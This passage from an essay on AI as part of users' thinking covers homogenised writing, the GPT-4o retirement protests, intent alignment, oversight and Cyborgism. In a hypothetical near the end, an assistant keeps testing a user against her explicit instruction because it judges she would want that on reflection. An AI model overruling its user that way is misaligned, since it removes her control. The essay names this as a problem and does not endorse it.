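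Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a chatbot. Extensive use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and people without a firm opinion may have used it more. The study of revisions is stronger evidence, because students and models worked from the same drafts.

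Other evidence suggests that AI changes style more than substance. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, in which AI made the writing more uniform but left the core content unchanged.

Ideas can become more alike even when each one is good. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT for tasks such as designing a toy produced ideas that judges rated more creative. A later analysis found that only 6% of the toy ideas produced with ChatGPT were unlike all the others, compared with 100% of those produced without it. A user who sees one suggestion can't tell that the model has given her neighbour a similar one. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) cautions that the original experiment tested individual creativity on everyday problems, so it may not show what happens when a group needs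 a range of ideas.

Training a model on people's ratings may help make its users' writing more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a study by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a model trained only to predict text, or with one also trained on human feedback. Essays written with the model trained on human feedback varied less across authors. Developers should expect something like this when they merge many raters' preferences into one reward signal.

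The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026). In two trials, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera. Half of each group could use a chatbot however they liked. Most of these participants asked it for a complete draft, and the drafts were very similar, with many stories opening with "I woke up". But people rarely submitted a draft unchanged. After their edits, the texts were nearly as varied as those written without a chatbot, though still more alike on most measures.

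Jo and Raghavan also offered some participants a bonus for originality and others one for technical quality. The originality bonus made texts written with AI clearly more varied in the camera trial, but in the smaller story trial the difference could have been chance. Even with this bonus, the texts were less varied than those people wrote alone. Participants with more experience of AI relied on its suggestions more and wrote more similar texts, so practice doesn't seem to prevent the loss of variety.

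Whether the AI asks questions or supplies ideas also affects how varied people's ideas are. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's product ideas became more varied after they talked to an assistant that asked them questions. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a study of metaphors, found that a varied group of writers kept its advantage when using AI only if people still generated the ideas themselves. An assistant that asks questions starts from what each user already has in mind, which differs from person to person, while one that supplies ideas starts from weights that all its users share.

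### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The provider can also replace the shared part. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. Some users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that newer models offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm to replace what people had liked about it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* puts the number of people affected at about 800,000. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, so the 0.1% doesn't show how many non-paying users would have chosen it.

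*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the first protest. About 13% described practical dependence, such as that of a business owner who had learned over time how to get good work out of the model. About 27% described attachment to it as a companion. One user, who had named the assistant Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The user still had the notes and the name, but thought that Rui depended on the weights.

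Of the posts that described the change in terms such as "forced", 52% mentioned users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The 52% figure comes from only 31 posts.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a larger study, also covers the second withdrawal. It uses 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among those that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% asked it to keep or restore the model. Only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives. An AI model sorted the posts, and Wu's checks on its accuracy are incomplete. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, fewer than 1% of the 800,000 people affected, and people who used the hashtag usually supported the campaign, so the posts are evidence of what the protesters wanted but not of how most users felt.

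People disagree about how to interpret the protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* objects that this treats users' accounts of what they lost as symptoms. Both could be right about different people. The warning is somewhat plausible for this model, since OpenAI had already withdrawn one of its updates for flattery. But it doesn't fit the business owner well, because she lost a working method and could say what it had done for her.

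Users who wanted to keep the model had few ways to do so. Some tried to build their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Developers can pay to use fixed versions of OpenAI's models directly, but according to Wu the most recent fixed version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, which makes it older than the one ChatGPT users knew. Models no longer stay in ChatGPT for long. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o.

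A provider can also switch the model a user is talking to without retiring any model. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected. A user therefore can't assume they are still talking to the model they chose, the way Otto can assume he is still reading the notebook he opened.

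### Whose permission does a provider need?

*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* argues that restrictions like this one affect the conditions under which people think. If a system takes part in someone's reasoning, interrupting it, redirecting it or limiting its memory interferes with her reasoning as well as with a product. The paper connects this to cognitive liberty, a person's right to control her own mental processes. It also objects that the company imposing a restriction decides whether it counts as interference.

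According to the paper, providers record the harm when a user becomes dependent or deluded, but not the harm when they interrupt a conversation that was helping someone think, through measures such as reminders to take a break or advice to start a new chat. The paper argues that a long exchange with an AI may be one of the few settings in which some autistic users can think easily, because they don't have to watch faces or guess at hidden meanings.

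Providers should count both kinds of mistake, but the argument doesn't justify giving each user a veto over changes. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in April 2025, it changed the conditions of many people's thinking, as it had when it released the update. It would have been absurd to leave the flattery in place until every user agreed. Users also aren't always the best judges of whether a conversation is helping them, as Ben's two sleepless weeks suggest. The argument does support requiring providers to state the reason for a restriction, measure whom it harms, and let users challenge it.

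Several proposals would give users more than that.

| Proposal | What the user gains | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Longer notice | Time to test a replacement and adapt her habits | The model still disappears |
| Export of notes, instructions and conversations | The personal parts of the assistant | Another model may interpret them differently |
| Continued access to a fixed version | The model as she knows it | Someone has to pay to run it, and its faults remain |
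| A model on her own computer | Control over every change | She needs the equipment and skill, and must install corrections herself |
| Public ownership | A say in decisions through public institutions | One public model would still give everyone the same errors |

Lai recommends planned endings that include archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Wu's reference point for AI models is programming, where companies that withdraw a service other software relies on are expected to warn developers and point them to a substitute. Two weeks' notice may be enough for someone who occasionally asks for recipes, but it is very little for someone who has spent a year fitting her work to how one model behaves. The loss can also go beyond inconvenience, as Rita Leggett's grief for her seizure-warning implant shows.

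Autonomy goes furthest, objecting to private ownership of the devices people think with. It compares these devices to water and electricity, which are publicly owned in many towns, and proposes open standards, cooperative or public ownership, subsidised access and a public AI agency. It also takes up the philosopher Seth Lazar's idea of assistants that run on users' own machines and stand between users and the large platforms.

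Public ownership would remove the commercial reasons for prolonging conversations or selling attention, but a government that ran the assistant would have its own reasons to influence what citizens think. Locally run models would protect users from both sets of incentives. They would also spread control more widely, but many people might download the same model and so share its errors.

### Users who want opposite things

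Suppose Piet lives on Marta's street and wants it closed to cars. He and Marta use the same model to write to the council. The model can be faithful to both, because fidelity depends on how well each letter reflects its writer's reasons. It can cite lost deliveries in Marta's letter and the safety of Piet's children in his, as long as the software keeps their notes separate.

When people disagree about a question, a model may edit one side's writing more faithfully than the other's. The models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested made essays more neutral about self-driving cars or more favourable to them. A writer who already liked the cars would lose less of her argument than one who opposed them, even if both asked for the same light edit. Evaluators should therefore measure fidelity separately for each side, because an average over all users could look good even if one side's writing always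 came out weaker.

The difficulty grows when users bargain with each other. Suppose a hospital would raise a pharmacist's pay by up to 26% to recruit her, and she would accept as little as 14%. If both sides ask the same model what raise would be fair and it answers 15%, they will probably settle there, well below the midpoint of 20%. Advisers who made independent errors would favour pharmacists in some negotiations and hospitals in others. A shared model would make the same error in every negotiation, and neither side would notice because both would have been given the same figure.

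Identical advice can also fail because too many people follow it. If 300 pharmacists with similar notes ask which vacancy suits them best, the model may send them all to the same one. The recommendation could be faithful to each of them and still be bad for nearly all of them, since only one can get the job.

### Does a personal assistant solve the problem?

Giving each user a more personal assistant might not by itself restore what Otto had. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model of writers who adapt their style to an assistant that may also adapt to them. The writers either converge on one style or settle into different ones, depending on whether they share an assistant or each have their own, and on whether their writing changes it.

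Sharing an assistant can make people's writing more alike. Suppose two writers are ten points apart on some scale of style, and each week they move a fifth of the way towards their assistant's style. If they share an assistant, the gap shrinks by a fifth each week and is about one point after ten weeks. If each assistant imitates its own user, the gap stays at ten.

In the second case, though, neither writer learns anything from the other, which is more serious with opinions. An assistant that imitated Ben's reasoning would have kept him different from everyone else by confirming his theory about the coil. Two neighbours whose assistants each agreed with them would not grow more alike, but they might find it harder to understand each other.

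Personalization may also leave shared errors in place. Marta's notes affect which facts the model selects and how it words them, but they seldom correct errors in its weights. If she and Piet received opposing arguments based on the same false figure, even a debate between them wouldn't expose it.

A designer should therefore make some parts of an assistant personal and not others. Joan and another pharmacist should each get advice that follows their own rule about evenings, but the answer to a factual question should not depend on who asks. An evaluator could test this by having Marta and Piet each ask what happened to sales on the neighbouring street, and then ask for a letter to the council. The sales figures should match and come with a source that either of them can open, while the letters should differ as much as Marta's and Piet's reasons do.

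## Is this a new alignment problem or the old one renamed?

An assistant that gives Marta and Piet the same sales figures but writes each a different letter seems to be doing just what each of them wants. If fidelity means only that, the idea of the extended mind adds little to alignment besides new vocabulary. The opposing view is that when a person thinks with an AI, evaluators have to judge something other than the AI.

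### Translating the goals

Christiano defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its user wants, and people's wants include how others decide on their behalf as well as the outcomes. A client may want her accountant to follow her own cautious rule about debt, even if a bolder rule would make her richer. Joan's rule about evenings is the same kind of want, so an assistant that replaces it with a weighted sum has misunderstood what she wants. Alignment researchers have long studied how a machine can infer what people want from incomplete evidence. An assistant would then achieve fidelity by trying to do what Joan wants and inferring it correctly.

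Inspectability corresponds to oversight in alignment. Operators need to see what a system is doing before they can correct or stop it, so developers keep records of what AI agents do. Joan oversees her AI on a small scale when she opens the original sentence behind "dislikes managing people".

Non-manipulation can be restated as a rule against tampering with the preferences the system is supposed to serve. The example of Bob, whom an AI might turn into a conspiracy theorist, doesn't depend on whether the AI is part of his mind. Transparency-in-use can be restated as ease of use, and the removal test as a check on whether users have kept the skills they wanted to keep.

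Even if the AI is part of the user's mind, it may still be possible to compare that part with the rest. A smoker's craving is her own, but she can ask whether it serves what she has decided to do. Joan could likewise accept that her notes are among her beliefs and still ask whether the part of her mind that runs on a company's computers serves the rest of her.

According to this argument, the new goals describe what people who rely heavily on an assistant are likely to want. They are useful to developers because Christiano's definition doesn't specify what anyone wants, but they add that detail without replacing the definition.

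### What the translation leaves out

The case for treating this as a new problem starts with what an evaluator has to test. Suppose several pharmacists of equal ability use the same assistant to answer 100 questions about drug interactions, 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar. Working alone, each pharmacist would get 90% of the familiar questions and 40% of the unfamiliar ones right, while the assistant would get 70% and 80%.

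| When the pharmacist follows the assistant | Correct answers out of 100, on average |
|---|---|
| Never | 65 |
| On 50 questions chosen at random | 70 |
| Always | 75 |
| On the 50 unfamiliar questions | 85 |

The assistant is the same in every row, and so are any intentions it has. Gutoreva and colleagues cite a framework that divides such shortfalls into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong questions. The pharmacist who always follows the assistant loses ten correct answers because she follows it too often. The one who follows it on a random 50 questions does so the right number of times, but loses 15 because she can't tell when it knows better than she does. Studying the assistant alone would reveal neither problem.

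The assistant makes the same mistakes in both cases, so the difference between 70 and 85 depends on how well the pharmacist's trust matches the assistant's strengths. A defender of the translation therefore can't explain the difference by replying that intent alignment allows for honest mistakes.

The user may also be unable to check the AI independently. An employer who doubts her assistant can usually judge him with a mind he did little to form, but when Joan doubts her AI, she may consult notes it shortened and remember reasons it suggested. The difference is a matter of degree, because long-serving human advisers also shape their employers, and Joan still has her family and her own memory to consult. Even so, an evaluator can't take her approval as independent evidence that the assistant serves her well.

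The last difference is that the removal test can show that the user is worse off, because it examines the user herself. In Christiano's definition, she sets the standard the AI has to meet, so nothing about her can count as a failure. If Joan's judgment worsens, what she wants may change with it, and an assistant that keeps up with those changes remains aligned.

### Mutual regulation

Gutoreva and colleagues describe people's view of AI as moving from a tool to a social partner to a part of the self. They argue that at this last stage alignment has to come from the way the person and the AI regulate each other, and can't come from constraining the AI from outside. The person sets goals, makes value judgments and interprets the context, while the AI finds patterns and combines large amounts of information. Gutoreva and colleagues accept some loss of skill, since people have always passed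 mental work to aids such as writing. They worry about delegation without structure, where the AI takes over the evaluating and the person takes on nothing in its place.

Gutoreva and colleagues consider the objection that older research on automation already covers this problem. Under that approach, designers decide how much a machine should do and try to give operators an accurate idea of when to trust it. The researchers reply that this assumes the operator can take back control, an assumption that fails once the tool has changed the ways of thinking she would use to supervise it. They add that AI can influence people before they begin to deliberate, as a news feed does by determining which stories they think about. Other researchers call this layer of influence System 0, but nobody has yet tested the idea directly.

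Another objection is that mutual regulation requires partners who share goals and adapt to each other at similar speeds. One answer is that people often coordinate well despite unequal contributions, as experts do with novices. That answer deals with unequal ability, but not with a partner that a company can replace overnight.

The reply about supervision identifies a real weakness in the older approach, but mutual regulation has one too. Anything that regulates needs a target, as a heating system needs a temperature setting. When Ben says his coil beats light and his assistant disagrees, mutual constraint doesn't determine which of them should give way. Because Gutoreva and colleagues leave goals and value judgments to the person, the target is once again what the person wants. They also propose measuring how far people's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions, but a large difference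 could mean either that someone thinks independently or that she ignores good advice. They describe co-regulation as a requirement designers can specify, but acknowledge that how to measure its main concepts remains an open problem.

### Continuous evaluation

Oliveira uses the extended mind to challenge what he calls the Standard model of AI, the assumption that machines will stay under our control and pursue our goals as we meant them. He traces the criticism to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". In one of his examples, a simulated two-legged robot had to get from one point to another, and a program that could redesign its body made it so tall that it could cover the distance by falling over. Oliveira thinks that once a person and an intelligent machine form a single thinking system, a dispute over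 who controls it is inevitable.

Much of this supports the renaming argument. Alignment researchers don't assume that machines will do what we meant, and the falling robot is a standard kind of failure in their field. Oliveira's case against the Standard model draws heavily on one of these researchers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

Oliveira's distinctive worry is that people will lose track of which part of the system is acting. Under the parity principle, it doesn't matter whether a contribution comes from inside or outside the head, and he fears that someone who can't identify the source of an action may be unable to stop it. But the principle is a test of what counts as thinking, and applying it hides nothing from the user. Otto can still see that his notebook is a notebook. The worry is more justified for an assistant's unmarked summaries, which Joan may mistake for her own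 words.

Oliveira's remedy is maintainability, which requires the person to keep evaluating an outside object and remove it if it stops being reliable, accessible and trusted. He argues that checking these conditions only when the object joins the system would make no sense. When a reviewer asked what would happen if the AI took over this evaluation, Oliveira replied that designers must make the AI subordinate to the person before release and give it an off switch. He also advises people not to couple their minds with AI until they understand it better.

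An off switch and continuous evaluation both restore the separate human supervisor of the older approach to alignment. An off switch is a sensible safeguard, but it doesn't undo what the AI has already changed in its user. Continuous evaluation depends on the evaluator's judgment, so it works worst when the AI has already weakened that judgment.

### Keeping the human as the only one steering

Another proposal tries to avoid a dispute over control by using an AI that has no goals of its own. *Cyborgism* (Kees and Janus, 2023) aims to speed up alignment research without building autonomous AI researchers. It proposes using language models trained only to predict text, without the further training that makes them assistants. Kees and Janus think of an agent as something whose preferences repeatedly nudge its thoughts in one direction. In their cyborg, only the human's preferences do this, so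 "the human is the only one steering", even if the model does much of the thinking. A trained assistant would add a second set of preferences, hidden inside a neural network.

Janus built a program called Loom for working this way. It shows several continuations of a text. The user picks one to continue from and can return to the others later. Janus often wrote very little and steered the text by choosing among versions of a passage, on average fewer than five but sometimes 100 or more.

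By a rough calculation, such choices determine little of the text. Choosing one of five equally likely versions supplies log₂5, or about 2.3, bits of information, and choosing one of 100 supplies about 6.6. English carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a paragraph of 500 letters contains about 500 bits. Even the choice from 100 versions accounts for only about 1.3% of the paragraph. The rest comes from the earlier text and from the model. A small share can still be enough to steer the text, and many choices add up over a long one, but the text also tends to drift because a language model favours what people usually write.

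One objection in the discussion of *Cyborgism* was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person is still in control of the cyborg she has joined. Kees agreed that this was important and said the whole point was to work out how to keep the human fully in control. Someone also suggested that the result might be a new goal that neither the human nor the machine had before. Another reader thought it was too simple to say that the model has no part in the steering, since it also shapes the route and the characters it writes can seem to pursue goals. These objections are versions of the problem of the missing standpoint, which removing the model's own goals doesn't solve.

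Another criticism was that the human would slow everything down. By Amdahl's law, the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If a researcher's own judgment takes two thirds of the time and the tools make everything else instantaneous, the work goes only 1.5 times as fast. The commenter who made this point doubted that the method would achieve even that, and expected autonomous agents to do better. Kees and Janus recognised the temptation to automate the human's part. They compared it to putting a computer in a missile to correct its course, which makes the missile more accurate but means the computer does some of the aiming. They also warned that their tools might not help much, or might help people who were making AI more capable rather than safer.

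One reader argued that the proposal only repeats the alignment problem, because people with vast new powers would themselves need restraints. This criticism is fair if the aim is to protect everyone else from these people. The proposal offers an answer to the narrower question of whose goals direct the thinking, but only for models without trained objectives. Most people now use assistants that have had the further training Kees and Janus wanted to avoid.

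### Three systems

Three cases can help compare the renaming and replacement arguments: an assistant that does what its user asks while her judgment weakens, a memory aid that accurately serves a mistaken user, and an agent that books travel without supervision.

| System | Judged by what the AI is trying to do | Judged by how the person fares with it |
|---|---|---|
| Joan's assistant answers her questions while her own judgment weakens | Succeeds, unless it ignores her wish to stay in practice | Fails if she ends up less able to work without it than when she started |
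| A memory aid returns the wrong address that Twin Otto wrote down | No verdict on a notebook; an assistant should help him reach the museum | The record is accurate, but he goes to the wrong street |
| An agent books a trip while its user sleeps | Succeeds if it is trying to book the trip she asked for | Adds little |

Suppose Joan, a pharmacist, has asked her assistant about drug interactions for two years and it has answered well, but she now misses dangerous combinations that she used to notice. According to the renaming argument, she wants to remain a good pharmacist, so an assistant that was trying to do what she wants would have offered her practice. This works as long as she wants that, but suppose she now says she doesn't mind losing the skill. If she had said so at the beginning, she would be like a driver who is happy to rely on satellite navigation. If she stopped minding because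 years of easy answers made the skill seem unnecessary, the assistant may have caused her indifference. To treat these cases differently, an evaluator has to know how her wants changed. Her patients are also at risk if the system fails, whatever she wants.

Intent alignment can't be used to judge Twin Otto's notebook, which correctly gives back the wrong address he wrote, 51st Street. Suppose he instead uses software that can look up the museum. He wants to see the exhibition, so the software could serve that want by quietly changing the entry to 53rd Street, and he would arrive. But if the entry is one of his beliefs, the software has changed a belief without giving him a reason. It could also be wrong about what the entry is for. The entry might record where he had arranged to meet a friend before going in. The renaming argument and the replacement argument both support leaving the entry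 alone and showing the museum's own address beside it. The renaming argument does so by adding another want, that nobody should edit his memory without telling him. On the replacement argument, keeping what he stored is already part of what makes something a good memory.

The travel agent is the easiest case for intent alignment. Joan asks it to book flights and a hotel for a conference, and it works for hours while she sleeps. Hernández-Orallo and Vold would call this outsourcing rather than extension. Joan needs to know that the agent is trying to arrange the trip she asked for, that it has kept to her budget, and that she can see and cancel what it did. Her dislike of early flights also matters, but as an instruction for the agent to follow. She may forget how to book travel herself and be happy about it.

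Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that claims based mainly on conversational models may not apply to agents that work over long periods, yet elsewhere in the paper they cite such agents as evidence that human supervision breaks down. Supervision may well break down, but that is a reason to control the agent more closely from outside, and it doesn't show that the agent is part of its user.

The same product can change roles within an hour. If the agent stops to ask which of two hotels Joan prefers and discusses them with her, she is thinking with it again. Hernández-Orallo and Vold want developers to distinguish autonomous systems from closely coupled ones, and for a product like this, developers would have to do so for each function.

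### Can a richer idea of what users want absorb the differences?

In each example, counting one more thing the user wants removes much of the disagreement. Joan wants to keep her skill, and Twin Otto wants nobody to alter his notes. For almost any goal that protects the user, someone can claim that she wants it, or would want it if she thought carefully. A broad enough account of what users want can therefore cover nearly every difference that concerns the user alone.

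Christiano's definition becomes less useful to a developer when "do what Joan wants" also covers how she wants her notes kept, which skills she wants to preserve and what influences she would accept. She may never have thought about most of these, and the more the definition covers, the harder it is to infer what she wants. The definition also excuses honest mistakes, which could make lost skills and slanted notes look less urgent than they are.

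Counting what users would want on reflection also gives someone else the authority to say what they really want. Suppose Joan tells her assistant to stop testing her on drug interactions, but it continues because it judges that, on reflection, she would want to stay in practice. It is then overruling her while claiming to do what she wants. Even what Joan would want on reflection can't substitute for the interests of her patients.

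Some critics would align an assistant to standards that suit its role, as people do with professionals, instead of to preferences. A good doctor doesn't prescribe antibiotics for a cold because the patient wants them, and she doesn't have to claim that he secretly wants to go without. This approach fits the three systems fairly well, because recall, advice and booking are different roles with different standards. It also explains why Joan's patients matter. But it shifts authority from the user to whoever writes the standards. People may reasonably disagree about what counts as good advice on whether to change jobs, and it's even harder to say who should write the standards for a part of someone's mind.

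Judging the person and the AI together also has a drawback. In the drug-interaction example, a pharmacist who always follows the assistant gets ten more answers right than one who never does. If the assistant were better than the pharmacist on every question, she would score highest by passing on its answers. An evaluator who looked only at the pair's results would therefore recommend that she stop thinking about the questions. To object, the evaluator would need another reason to keep her involved. For example, she may want to make her own decisions, or she may one day have to work without the assistant.

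Each argument is partly right. The AI should still serve the person's aims, so Christiano's two-party relation still describes who has the final say. But it doesn't tell an evaluator how to check whether the AI serves her, because an AI that helps form her judgment can influence both her skills and her approval. The same difficulty arises when an AI only scaffolds her thinking, so it depends on how much the AI influences her, not on whether it is literally part of her mind.

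### What designers would do differently

The two views lead to different decisions only where the AI takes part in the user's thinking.

| Decision | Judging only what the AI is trying to do | Also judging how the person fares |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Examine the model's answers and reasoning | Also follow people who use it for weeks, and test them before they start and without it afterwards |
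| Questions that Joan used to answer herself | Answer them, and offer practice if she seems to want it | By default, ask for her answer first on some of them |
| A saved note that conflicts with an outside source | Correct it if she would probably want that | Keep the note and show the correction beside it |
| Evidence of what she wants | Her latest instructions and choices | Also the wishes she recorded at the start, which the software can't rewrite |
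| Overnight bookings | A budget, a record and a way to cancel | The same |

A developer who thinks this is the old alignment problem renamed could still make every choice in the right-hand column, on the grounds that users want these protections. But when a user hasn't asked for them, that developer, who judges only the AI's intentions, would wait for evidence that she wants to keep her skills in practice. A developer who sees a new problem would provide practice by default and let her decline it.

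Practice need not take long. If Joan asks 40 questions a day and the assistant asks for her own answer first on four of them, at two minutes each, she spends eight minutes practicing. Nobody has tested whether four a day would keep her skill intact, so a developer would have to measure it. Joan should be able to switch the feature off when only her own abilities are at stake. The hospital might still require it to protect patients, but it should say so and not claim that Joan really wants the practice.

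Loom suggests another choice. One commenter on *Cyborgism* described feeling no barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, much as a player stops noticing a video game controller. Janus had designed interfaces to produce this feeling, but found that seeing many continuations at once made each one less affecting, because it showed how arbitrary each was. An assistant could likewise show Joan two separately generated lists of pros and cons for the hospital job. If one favoured taking the job and the other favoured staying, she would know not to rely heavily on either. If they agreed, she would learn less, because one model can make the same mistake twice.
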